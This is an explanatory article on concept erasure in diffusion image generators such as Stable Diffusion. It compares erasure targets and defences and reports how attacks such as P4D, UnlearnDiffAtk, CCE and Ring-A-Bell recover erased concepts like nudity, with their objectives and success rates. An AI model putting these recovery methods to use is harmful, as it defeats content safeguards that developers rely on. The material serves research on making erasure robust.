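# Adversarial erasure targets in diffusion model unlearning

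## How concept erasure works and what an erasure target is

Concept erasure changes a trained image generator so that it stops producing one chosen thing, such as an artist's style, a kind of object or nudity. Developers do this by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. When somebody asks the altered model for the erased concept, it still has to output something, and the erasure target is the output that training pushes it towards. Most methods fix this target before training starts. A smaller group searches for it during training, in the hope of making the concept harder to bring back or doing less damage to the model's other outputs.

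The alternative to erasure is to remove the unwanted images from the training data and retrain the model. Stability AI did this for version 2.0 of its image generator Stable Diffusion, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate requests through versions 1.4 and 2.0. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), makes 1,000 small updates to the existing model and requires only the name of the concept.

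Researchers often call concept erasure "unlearning", which can confuse it with an older problem. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of particular training examples, for instance when a person invokes a right to be forgotten. Nobody could list all the pictures that taught a model what nudity looks like, so concept erasure changes how the model responds to a prompt, without reference to the training data.

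### From noise to picture

Most erasure research uses Stable Diffusion, first released in August 2022. It is a latent diffusion model, a design from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues' *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). It has three parts. An autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller array of numbers, called a latent, and can expand a latent back into an image. A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, the vectors that represent its words. The U-Net sits between them and is a neural network with about 860 million adjustable numbers, or weights, in the early versions.

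The U-Net has one job, which is to estimate noise. During training, a program takes a captioned image, compresses it to a latent, picks a random step $t$ and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$, more of it the higher $t$ is. The U-Net receives the noisy latent $z_t$ and the caption's embedding $c$, and outputs its estimate of the noise, written $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth:

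$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c)\big\|^2$$

The caption helps because a very noisy latent shows little of the picture. If the caption mentions a spaniel, an estimate that leaves something spaniel-shaped behind will usually be more accurate. The words reach the U-Net through cross-attention layers, which compare each region of the image with each word's embedding and pass the region information from the words that match it best.

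Generation runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise, and at each step the U-Net predicts the noise and the program subtracts some of it, until a clean latent remains for the autoencoder to expand. To make the result follow the prompt more closely, the program asks for two predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt (the unconditional prediction, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$), and exaggerates the difference. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write this step, known as classifier-free guidance, as

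$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + \alpha\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big), \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

The term in brackets is the direction in which the prompt shifts the prediction, and reversing it gives one of the two common kinds of erasure target.

### The erasure objective

Erasure starts with two copies of the model. One, with weights $\theta_0$, stays frozen and serves as a record of the original behaviour. The other, with weights $\theta$, undergoes fine-tuning. In the general form that Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, give, the objective has two terms:

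$$\min_\theta \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_e) - \epsilon_{\text{target}}\big\|^2}_{\text{erasing loss}} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_r) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, c_r)\big\|^2}_{\text{retention loss}}$$

Here $c_e$ is the prompt for the erased concept and $\epsilon_{\text{target}}$ is the erasure target, a noise prediction computed from the frozen copy. The erasing loss is small when the fine-tuned model's prediction for $c_e$ is close to $\epsilon_{\text{target}}$. The retention loss penalises any difference between the fine-tuned and original models' predictions for prompts $c_r$ that should keep working. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retention loss relative to the erasing loss.

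One way to erase a concept without a target is to train the model to be bad at generating it. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, maximising the ordinary training loss on images of the concept while penalising changes to the weights. Closely related concepts deteriorated more than under a method with a target, which led the researchers to ask what the model should generate instead.

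Fine-tuning can edit the U-Net, the text encoder or only some layers of either. Gandikota and colleagues edit cross-attention layers to remove an artist's style, because those layers respond to the artist's name. They edit the other layers to remove nudity, which can appear in response to prompts that never mention it.

### Replacement and negated targets

Take the English springer, a breed of spaniel, as the erased concept. A replacement target is the frozen model's prediction for some other concept:

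$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, \text{“Clumber spaniel”})$$

If fine-tuning succeeds, the model generates a Clumber spaniel when asked for an English springer. The replacement could also be "dog", "a photo" or an empty prompt. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that replacing springers with a closely related concept, such as "dog", should change the weights less than replacing them with something generic, such as an empty prompt. Kumari and colleagues likewise replace Grumpy Cat with "cat" and Van Gogh paintings with "painting".

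A negated target names no substitute. It starts from the unconditional prediction and subtracts the springer's own direction:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t) - \eta\,\big(\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, \text{“English springer”}) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t)\big)$$

This is the formula of ESD, and $\eta$ controls how hard it pushes. Suppose fine-tuning matches the target exactly and leaves the unconditional prediction alone. Putting the result into the guidance formula then gives the unconditional prediction minus $\alpha\eta$ times the springer direction. The word that used to pull the picture towards springers now drives it away from them, with the same amplification. Nothing in the formula determines what the picture will show instead. (At $\eta = 0$ the push vanishes and the negated target becomes a replacement target with an empty prompt, so the two kinds meet there.)

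Researchers have not settled which replacement is best. *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* (Novello, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) reports that close replacements keep the output relevant to the prompt but seem more likely to let the concept return if someone fine-tunes the model again. Distant replacements resist this better but produce images unrelated to the prompt. Both this paper and Kumari and colleagues call the erased concept the "target" and the replacement the "anchor", which can confuse readers.

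### Three places for an optimiser

In the simplest methods, a person chooses everything in the objective except the weights. More elaborate methods use an optimiser to make one or more of those choices, typically searching for a new value before each weight update. The optimiser can choose the prompt being erased, the target or the concepts protected, and the methods differ mainly in which of these they optimise.

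*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents AdvUnlearn, which optimises the prompt. It searches for an adversarial prompt that makes the current model produce the supposedly erased concept, then trains against that prompt instead of the concept's plain name. It uses the same formula for the target as ESD.

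Erasure damages some concepts more than others, so it makes sense to search for the ones to protect. Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, generated 200 images per concept before and after an erasure and measured how well each set matched its prompt. Erasing "nudity" hurt "women", "men" and "person" but barely affected "garbage truck", while erasing "garbage truck" hurt "boat", "car" and "bus". Neutral prompts such as "a photo", which earlier methods had protected by default, changed little in either case, so protecting them did little for the concepts that erasure damaged. Adversarial Preservation therefore looks for the concept whose prediction has shifted most and adds it to the retention loss. The final method searches a vocabulary of real words, because a free search through embedding space soon drifted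 to plain backgrounds in the object's colours. The erasure target remains a fixed neutral prompt.

The remaining option is to optimise the target. Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), the method in the 2025 paper by Bui and colleagues, searches for a replacement that spares other concepts. AEGIS aims to make the erasure harder to undo. It re-optimises an embedding, the adversarial erasure target (AET), and uses it in place of the concept's name inside a negated target.

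| Method | Introduced by | Prompt being erased | Erasure target | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Gandikota and colleagues | concept's name | negated, fixed | no separate term |
| Concept Ablation | Kumari and colleagues | prompts with the concept's name | replacement, chosen by the user | the replacement concept |
| AdvUnlearn | Zhang and colleagues | optimised | negated, ESD's formula | a chosen set of ordinary prompts |
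| Adversarial Preservation | Bui and colleagues | concept's name | neutral prompt, fixed | optimised |
| AGE | Bui and colleagues | concept's name | replacement, optimised | the same concept as the target |
| AEGIS | Li and colleagues | optimised | negated, with an optimised embedding | closeness to the original weights |

Several rows change more than the erasure target. AEGIS, for example, optimises the prompt as well as the target and drops retention prompts, so comparing complete methods cannot show how much the target alone contributes.

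### Reactivation and the usual measurements

Reactivation is the recovery of an erased concept from the fine-tuned model. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) describes two methods. An attacker can optimise a prompt to bring the fine-tuned model's noise prediction as close as possible to the original model's prediction for the erased concept. The attacker can also probe the model without optimisation, for example by giving it a partly finished image to complete. Both methods have recovered concepts that seemed erased.

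The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts for which an attack recovers the concept, so lower is better for the defender. A separate classifier decides what counts as recovery. Li and colleagues use a nudity detector for nudity, a network fine-tuned on paintings for artistic style and a standard image classifier for objects. They also report the rate before any attack, and the gap can be large. After ESD had erased nudity, 20.42% of their test prompts still produced it with no attack at all, and 76.05% did so under attack. A second table in the same paper puts the figure under attack at 73.24%, which is a reason not to read much into differences of a few points. Their object tests use 50 prompts per class, so there a single prompt moves the rate by two points. (Some authors use other names. The "erasure success rate" of Kim and Qi counts images in which the concept is still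 present, so despite its name a low value means success.)

A model that outputs only grey images would have a perfect ASR, so researchers also report retention. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones (lower is better), and the CLIP score measures how well each image matches its prompt (higher is better). Li and colleagues compute both from 10,000 images generated from the captions of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an FID of 16.70 and a CLIP score of 0.311. ScissorHands, an erasure method that prunes weights aggressively, cuts the ASR for "garbage truck" to 2% under one attack but raises the FID to 67.76.

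Neither retention measure reveals much about damage to concepts closely related to the erased one. Both average over thousands of everyday scenes, few of which involve rare dog breeds or minor Impressionists, while the damage that Bui and colleagues measured in 2024 was concentrated among related concepts. FID can also improve for reasons unrelated to retention. One method in Li and colleagues' "garbage truck" test has an FID of 16.14, slightly better than the original model's, but stops none of the attacks.

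### What the attacker holds

An attacker with prompt access can submit text to a service and see the images it returns. An attacker with the model's weights can also compute gradients, which measure how a small change to any number inside the model affects the output. With gradients, the attacker can optimise an adversarial prompt instead of guessing at one. The attacker can also feed in an embedding that no text would produce, or retrain the model. If the erasure edited only the text encoder, the attacker may be able to swap the original encoder back in.

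Kim and Qi say that access to the diffusion model is rare in practice. That is fair for a commercial service that keeps its model on its own servers, but not for Stable Diffusion, whose code and weights anyone can download and run on a home computer. Gandikota and colleagues point out that users could easily disable the safety filter in its first release because they had the code. This was their main argument for erasing concepts from the weights themselves. They claimed that even a user with the weights could not circumvent such an erasure, but the reactivation results contradict this claim.

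Open weights also limit what erasure can achieve. Anyone who wants nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 can download the original model. Erasure protects an open model only if the developer applies it before release and never publishes the unerased weights. The attacker then has no original model to imitate, though some later attacks don't need one.

Keeping the diffusion model's weights private offers limited protection, because the text encoder is often a public model and an attacker can optimise prompts against that alone. In Li and colleagues' tests, such an attack made the ESD model generate nudity on 69.72% of prompts, compared with 73.24% for an attack that used the diffusion model itself.

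## Erased Stable Diffusion: a fixed target and the attacks that recover the concept

ESD appeared in March 2023 as one of the first methods to erase a concept by fine-tuning, and researchers still compare new methods with it, as in *FlowErase-RL* (2026). Gandikota and colleagues derived its negated target from the aim of making images of the concept less likely. This derivation helps explain why the attacks work.

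### From a probability to a noise prediction

Let $P_{\theta_0}(x)$ be the probability that the original model generates the image $x$ without a prompt, and $P_{\theta_0}(c \mid x)$ the probability that $x$ shows the concept $c$. Gandikota and colleagues want a new model with

$$P_\theta(x) \;\propto\; \frac{P_{\theta_0}(x)}{P_{\theta_0}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

For an image that clearly shows a springer, $P_{\theta_0}(c \mid x)$ is close to 1, so the division changes almost nothing. For an image with a 1% chance of showing a springer, the division multiplies its weight by 100 when $\eta = 1$. Because probabilities must add up to one, the springer images become less likely, and a larger $\eta$ lowers their probability further.

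A diffusion model doesn't output $P_{\theta_0}(c \mid x)$, but Bayes' rule rewrites it as $P_{\theta_0}(x \mid c)\,P(c)/P_{\theta_0}(x)$. Substituting this and taking logarithms gives

$$\log P_\theta(x) = \log P_{\theta_0}(x) - \eta\,\big(\log P_{\theta_0}(x \mid c) - \log P_{\theta_0}(x)\big) + \text{constant}$$

The next step is to take the gradient with respect to the image, which removes the constant. The gradient of a log-probability is the direction in which an image becomes more probable. By a result called Tweedie's formula, the model's noise prediction is this gradient multiplied by a negative number that depends only on the noise level. The number is the same in every term, so it cancels and leaves the negated target:

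$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t) - \eta\,\big(\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t)\big)$$

(The last step is an approximation. It performs the division separately at each noise level, which differs from dividing once and then adding noise.)

The derivation starts from what the model generates without a prompt, but ESD trains the edited model to match the resulting target only when the prompt is $c$. The loss doesn't require springers to become less likely under any other prompt. They often do as a side effect, because all prompts share the same weights.

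### A worked example

A noise prediction in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16,384 numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose that at some step the frozen model predicts $(2, 1)$ without a prompt and $(3, 3)$ for "English springer". The springer direction is the difference, $(1, 2)$. With $\eta = 1$ the target is $(2,1) - (1,2) = (1,-1)$, and with $\eta = 3$ it is $(-1,-5)$.

Before fine-tuning, the edited model predicts $(3,3)$, so its squared distance from the $\eta = 1$ target is $2^2 + 4^2 = 20$. Training minimizes this distance. Suppose it reaches zero and the unconditional prediction stays at $(2,1)$. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model's guided prediction for "English springer" is $(2,1) + 7.5 \times (1,2) = (9.5, 16)$. The edited model's is $(2,1) + 7.5 \times (-1,-2) = (-5.5, -14)$, on the opposite side of the unconditional prediction.

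Suppose a prompt describes a springer without naming the breed, and the frozen model predicts $(2.9, 2.8)$ for it. If fine-tuning doesn't change this prediction, guidance turns it into $(8.75, 14.5)$, which is close to the original springer result. An attacker who finds such a prompt can generate the springer again.

ESD makes its own training images. At each update, the edited model partly generates an image from the concept's name. The frozen model then makes two noise predictions for that unfinished image, one with the name and one without, and ESD combines them into the training target.

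A larger $\eta$ erases more of the target concept but does more damage to other concepts. With $\eta = 1$, Gandikota and colleagues cut the number of images with exposed body parts by 83%, from 796 to 134, while a classifier's accuracy on images of ten kinds of object fell by 7%. With $\eta = 10$, the number of images with exposed body parts fell by 92% and the classifier's accuracy by 34%. Objects were harder to erase than nudity. When they erased each of the ten objects in turn, the classifier's average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased object and to 63.2% on the other nine. Accuracy on "church" was still 54.2% after erasure, partly because the fine-tuning sometimes removed the crosses and left the building.

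### Targets from constrained optimisation

An ESD user picks $\eta$ and accepts whatever degree of erasure results. Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding (2026), in *Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, instead fix the degree of erasure and look for the distribution of images that achieves it with the least change to the original model. Let $q$ be the original distribution, $q_u$ the distribution of images of the erased concept, and $p$ the new distribution. They measure change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D(p\,\|\,q)$, which is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over images drawn from $p$ and is zero when the two distributions are identical.

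Their reverse-KL problem minimises $D(p\,\|\,q)$ on condition that $D(p\,\|\,q_u)$ is at least some threshold $b$. The solution is a ratio,

$$p \;\propto\; \frac{q^{\,1/(1-\lambda)}}{q_u^{\,\lambda/(1-\lambda)}}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda < 1,$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ grows as the threshold gets stricter. Writing $\eta$ for $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ turns this into $q^{1+\eta}/q_u^{\eta}$, which is ESD's distribution after the Bayes step. So ESD's target is optimal for this particular problem, and $\eta = 1$ corresponds to $\lambda = 1/2$. The practical difference is that Khalafi and colleagues' algorithm adjusts the multiplier during training until the model meets the threshold. With several concepts to erase, each gets its own multiplier, so the stubborn ones receive more weight.

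Other ways of stating the problem give other targets. The forward-KL version swaps the order of the distributions inside each divergence, and its solution is a difference, $p \propto q - \lambda q_u$. It requires only sample images of what should go, which suits the removal of particular training pictures. The likelihood version keeps the reverse-KL objective but caps the average value of $q_u$ over the images that the new model generates. Its solution is $p \propto q\,e^{-\lambda q_u}$. (Both KL versions are non-convex problems, for which solving by multipliers can fail in general. Khalafi and colleagues prove that it works here.)

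The table shows how much the targets differ for a hypothetical model that generates only three kinds of image. Each formula is set to the strength that cuts springers from 20% of images to 0.25%.

| Image | Original, $q$ | Erased concept, $q_u$ | Ratio (ESD, $\eta = 1$) | Difference | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English springer | 20% | 90% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Another dog | 40% | 9% | 10% | 49% | 39% |
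| Truck | 40% | 1% | 90% | 51% | 60% |

The original model generates other dogs and trucks equally often. Under ESD's target, trucks become nine times as common as other dogs, because dividing by $q_u$ favors images unlike a springer, and trucks are the least like one. The exponential target has a milder effect because $e^{-\lambda q_u}$ is close to 1 wherever $q_u$ is small. ESD imposes its target only on the erased prompt, so the ratio column shows what a user would get by asking for a springer. This fits a criticism in *All but One* (2023) that ESD tends to map erased concepts to completely unrelated ones.

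Khalafi and colleagues found the same pattern in a mixture of three bell-shaped clusters, where ESD's target pushed the two retained clusters away from the erased one and the likelihood target did not. They also removed horses from Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures of cowboys. At the same level of erasure, the likelihood method changed the cowboys less than ESD's target did. These targets are ideals that a real network can only approximate, and they expect a poor fit when the erased and retained concepts are closely entangled. They measured erasure and retention under ordinary generation, without an attacker.

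*Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) speculates that the negated target causes some of ESD's trouble reducing nudity, noting that other methods built on negative guidance also struggled to reduce it past a certain point. The attacks give more direct evidence about where ESD fails.

### Four ways to recover the concept

Between August and October 2023, four papers described attacks that recover concepts ESD had erased. All four leave the edited model's weights unchanged and search for an input that brings the concept back. They differ in what they optimise and in what the attacker needs.

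Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting4Debugging*, use the original model as a guide. Their attack, P4D, starts with a prompt $P$ for which the original model generates the concept. It then searches for another prompt, $P^*$, that makes the edited model predict the same noise:

$$\min_{P^*}\; \big\|\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, P) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, P^*)\big\|^2$$

Here $z_t$ is a noised version of the image that the original model generated. If the two models' predictions agree throughout denoising, they produce the same image. Chin and colleagues tested P4D on 361 prompts that produced nudity in the original model but safe images in the ESD model. Even inserting random tokens recovered nudity for 14.13% of these prompts, and shuffling the words did so for 11.36%. P4D's better variant succeeded on 50.65%, and at least one of its two variants succeeded on 66.58%. Earlier prompt-optimisation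 techniques that used only one of the two models succeeded on between 12% and 27%, so comparing the two models seems to matter.

UnlearnDiffAtk, by Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, does without the original model. (Yimeng Zhang is first author of both this paper and the later AdvUnlearn paper.) The attack relies on the fact that a diffusion model can double as a classifier. Take an image, add known noise, and have the model estimate that noise under several candidate captions. The caption with the smallest error is the model's best description of the image. UnlearnDiffAtk fixes an image of the erased concept and looks for the caption that the edited model would choose for it. In full, this means comparing the caption with every alternative, but an inequality for convex functions bounds the objective by a sum in which the alternatives contribute only a constant.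 What remains is

$$\min_{c'}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c')\big\|^2$$

where $z_t$ is now the attacker's image with noise $\epsilon$ added. This is the loss that trained the diffusion model in the first place, except that the weights stay fixed and the prompt varies. Since the attacker knows the true noise, nothing has to come from the original model. The image doesn't have to come from it either. With images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 the attack succeeded on 73.94% of nudity prompts, against 76.05% with images from version 1.4, on which the ESD model was based. A developer who keeps the unerased weights private therefore gains little protection against this attack.

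Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, minimise the same loss over a larger space. Their attack, CCE, uses an existing technique called textual inversion to learn a new embedding from a few example images. The embedding doesn't have to correspond to any word, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk has to produce text. On ten object classes, the ESD models generated the erased object 0.2% of the time when prompted with its name and 60.1% of the time with the learned embedding, compared with 77.9% for the original model. Recovery ranged from 6.2% for cassette players, which the original model generated only 6.4% of the time, to 94.2% for parachutes. For golf balls it was 28.6%, compared with 96.2% for the original model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, still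 list textual inversion as a critical vulnerability of current erasure methods.

Ring-A-Bell requires the least access. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, collect pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the concept is present. They encode both prompts in each pair with a text encoder $f$ and average the differences:

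$$\hat c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(f(P_i^{\text{with}}) - f(P_i^{\text{without}})\big)$$

The result, $\hat c$, is a direction in embedding space that represents the concept. Ring-A-Bell adds a multiple of $\hat c$ to the embedding of an ordinary prompt and searches for text whose embedding is closest to the sum. ESD also isolates a concept by subtraction, but it subtracts noise predictions and then pushes the model away from the resulting direction. The attacker can run the whole search before using the edited model.

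Hsu and colleagues also relate P4D to a more general attack, which looks for a prompt that makes the edited model as likely to produce a whole sequence of denoising steps as the original model is with the original prompt. Minimising the KL divergence between the two distributions leads to P4D's loss summed over all the steps, whereas P4D itself samples one step at a time.

| Attack | Searches for | Attacker needs | ESD result before attack | Under attack |
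|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | text | weights of the edited and original models | 0%, by choice of prompts (nudity) | 50.65% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | text to add to a prompt | edited model's weights, an image of the concept | 20.42% (nudity) | 76.05% |
| CCE | an embedding | edited model's weights, several images, a way to insert the embedding | 0.2% (objects) | 60.1% |
| Ring-A-Bell | text | a text encoder | 12.63% (nudity) | 35.79% |

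The success rates in the table aren't directly comparable, because each paper chose its own prompts and its own rule for success. Chin and colleagues generated three images per prompt and counted a success if any of them contained nudity, while Hsu and colleagues generated only one. When Hsu and colleagues tried three settings of Ring-A-Bell and counted a prompt as a success if any setting worked, the success rate rose from 35.79% to 55.79%. Zhang and colleagues ran P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk on the same nudity prompts, where P4D succeeded 69.71% of the time and UnlearnDiffAtk 76.05%, a smaller gap than the one in the table.

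The AdvUnlearn paper by Zhang and colleagues measures its improvements against an attack success rate of 73.24%, the lower of the two nudity figures for ESD under UnlearnDiffAtk. The test has 142 prompts, so this rate represents 104 successes, compared with 108 for the higher figure of 76.05%. Li and colleagues report a rate of 20.42% without an attack, or 29 prompts. The attack success rate includes those 29, even though they needed no attack. Of the other 113 prompts, which ESD had handled safely, the attack succeeded on 75, or about two thirds.

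ESD resisted attack better on styles and objects, though the result for styles depends on how strict the test is. For Van Gogh's style, UnlearnDiffAtk raised the success rate from 2% to 32% when the classifier had to rank Van Gogh first among 129 styles, and from 16% to 76% when it only had to rank him in the top three. For objects, the rate rose from 14% to 60% for churches and from 2% to 24% for garbage trucks.

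### Two explanations

One explanation is that ESD never covered the other wordings. Its loss involves a single prompt, and the model's response to everything else depends on how far the change spreads. *CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for targeting one concept without considering related ones. Chin and colleagues suspect that ESD may only break the link between certain words and the unsafe images, and Pham and colleagues propose that erasure methods act as a filter on the input. The successes with no attack also support this explanation, since many of the benchmark's prompts never mention nudity. Li and colleagues' measurements support it too, since erasing "nudity" shifted the model's noise predictions for "naked" much more than those for "sexual" or "erotic".

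The other explanation is that the visual knowledge was never removed. ESD trains the model to respond differently to one prompt, and the easiest way to do that may be to leave most of what the model learned about the concept in place. For artistic styles this is partly true by design, since ESD edits only the cross-attention layers. CCE is the main evidence among these attacks, because it recovers the object from the edited weights without changing them. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) instead fine-tunes the erased model with ESD's guidance reversed, so that training reinforces the concept, and this restores the concept efficiently. Attackers have also recovered concepts without using the text prompt at all, which would be hard to explain if the only problem were wordings that the erasure didn't cover.

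Every recovery procedure used as evidence for surviving knowledge might instead teach the concept afresh. Further fine-tuning clearly could, while for CCE the question is partly open. Zhang and colleagues' AdvUnlearn paper attributes CCE's strength partly to textual inversion's ability to represent objects that the model never saw in training. Pham and colleagues anticipated this objection and tested it in two ways. They compared textual inversion on concepts that Stable Diffusion's training data probably covered well with textual inversion on concepts that it probably lacked. They also trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of the second model's data. In both experiments, inversion worked much worse for what the model had not learned. CCE is therefore unlikely to build whole objects from nothing, though a learned embedding could still fill in some of what erasure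 had damaged.

Knowledge of the concept might also survive because of how ESD is trained. The edited model generates the partly denoised images used in training, so they show less of the concept as erasure proceeds. Later updates therefore mostly correct the model's predictions for images that no longer contain the concept. An attacker who starts from a noised picture of the concept gives the model inputs that may have appeared only early in training.

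The two explanations are compatible, and ESD probably has both problems, but they call for different remedies. If the main problem is wordings that training missed, a defender can keep ESD's target and train on the prompts that attackers find. If the model still retains the knowledge itself, training on each new prompt blocks only one way to reach it, and an attacker who can choose any embedding has many others.

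## AdvUnlearn: training against adversarial prompts with the target unchanged

AdvUnlearn keeps ESD's formula for the target but trains on prompts that an attacker would find. Zhang and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS 2024. They borrowed the idea from adversarial training in image classification, which alters images until they fool the current classifier and then trains on them. For nudity, the final version cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 73.24% with ESD to 21.13%. Most of that drop appeared when they moved the training from the U-Net to the text encoder, so it is hard to say how much the adversarial prompts contributed.

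### An attacker inside the training loop

The method nests one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_{\text{erase}}(\theta, c^*) \quad\text{where}\quad c^* = \arg\min_{c'} \; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c') - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t, c_e)\big\|^2$$

The inner problem is the attacker's. It looks for a prompt $c'$, close to the concept's name $c_e$, that makes the edited model predict the same noise as the original model predicts for the name. This is the same loss as in the P4D attack. The outer problem is the defender's. It minimises ESD's loss with $c^*$ as the prompt to erase, plus a retention loss in the final version. (In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises. Here the two losses differ, which makes this a bilevel problem.)

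Running a full attack to convergence after every change to the weights would take too long, so AdvUnlearn alternates between short searches and single updates. Each of its 1,000 iterations has three steps:

1. Put a random embedding in front of the concept's name, as if it were an extra word.
2. With the weights fixed, adjust this embedding in 30 small gradient steps to lower the attacker's loss.
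3. With the embedding fixed, update the weights once to lower ESD's loss for the extended prompt and the retention loss for five ordinary prompts.

The position of the embedding makes a large difference. The final attack success rate for nudity was 21.13% when Zhang and colleagues used the embedding as a prefix, 36.63% when they replaced the concept's name with it, and 45.07% when they added it to the name's own embedding. One possible reason is that Stable Diffusion's text encoder processes text from left to right, so a prefix affects the embedding of every word after it.

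In the ESD example, the frozen model predicts $(2,1)$ without a prompt and $(3,3)$ for "English springer", so with $\eta = 1$ the target is $(1,-1)$. Suppose the edited model already predicts $(1,-1)$ for the name, but adding a prefix found by the search makes it predict $(2.9, 2.8)$. The attacker's loss is then only $0.1^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.05$. If the frozen model also predicts $(2.9, 2.8)$ for this prompt, ESD's formula gives a target of $(2,1) - (0.9, 1.8) = (1.1, -0.8)$, and the weight update moves the edited model's prediction towards that target.

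As Zhang and colleagues write the loss, the formula for the target stays fixed, but the target's value depends on the adversarial prompt. This could weaken the erasure, because the search uses only the edited model's response and may find a prefix that steers that model toward springers but has little effect on the frozen one. If the frozen model predicts $(2.2, 1.4)$ for the prompt, the target becomes $(1.8, 0.6)$, which is close to the unconditional prediction and hardly pushes the edited model away from springers.

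RACE, a related method, always computes the target from the concept's plain name. In *R.A.C.E*, Kim, Min and Yang (2024) compared this with putting the adversarial embedding into both halves of ESD's loss. The plain-name target lowered the share of nudity prompts that still produced nudity from 8% to 5% and improved the FID from 33.12 to 25.16. Both versions used adversarial training, so the choice of target matters even when the prompts are adversarial.

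At every training iteration in both AdvUnlearn and RACE, an attacker finds a new adversarial prompt and the defender updates the model's weights in response. The rule for what the model should output in place of the erased concept stays fixed throughout training. If a different target would be harder to undo or would do less damage to other concepts, neither method can find it.

### From plain adversarial training to the final version

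Zhang and colleagues reached the final method in stages, and reported the results for nudity at each one:

| Version | Part trained | Retention prompts | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | none | none | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | U-Net | none | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial prompts | U-Net | none | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 243 | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | text encoder | none | 3.52% | 59.10 |
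| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 243 | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Adding adversarial prompts to ESD lowered the attack success rate by about 30 percentage points but visibly damaged ordinary images. (The 43.48% is not a whole number of successes out of the usual 142 prompts, so this row may come from a slightly different test set.) ESD's loss has no term that protects other concepts, and training against a stream of attacks changes the weights more than training on one name.

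Adversarial training had worsened FID by 8.30 points and improved robustness by 30 points. The retention prompts recovered 6.60 points of FID but lost 21 points of robustness. As a result, AdvUnlearn on the U-Net was only slightly more robust than ESD, with a slightly worse FID.

Moving to the text encoder lowered the attack success rate by another 44 points and slightly improved the FID. Plain ESD on the text encoder had an even lower attack success rate, 3.52%, without any adversarial training, but its FID of 59.10 shows that it severely degraded the model's other outputs. The published tables don't include ESD on the text encoder with the retention prompts and ordinary training, so they don't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

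A later method, *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026), suggests that text encoders can resist text attacks without training on optimised attack prompts. It instead trains the encoder on pairs of prompts, such as one describing a topless woman in a garden and one describing a woman there in a summer dress. A second network is trained to distinguish the two kinds of prompt by their embeddings, while the encoder is trained to prevent this. The training takes five seconds. Across three collections of adversarial prompts, TEA's average attack success rate was 1.14%, compared with 1.38% for AdvUnlearn and 32.62% for ESD. Its CLIP score was also better than AdvUnlearn's, at 30.72 against 29.17 (on a scale 100 times the usual one).

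The choice of retention prompts had a surprisingly large effect. Each has the form "a photo of" followed by an object, with the objects drawn from the image collections ImageNet or COCO. A language model removes any prompt that might lead to the erased concept. Zhang and colleagues tried four sets of equal size:

| Source of objects | ASR without the filter | ASR with the filter | FID with the filter |
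|---|---|---|---|
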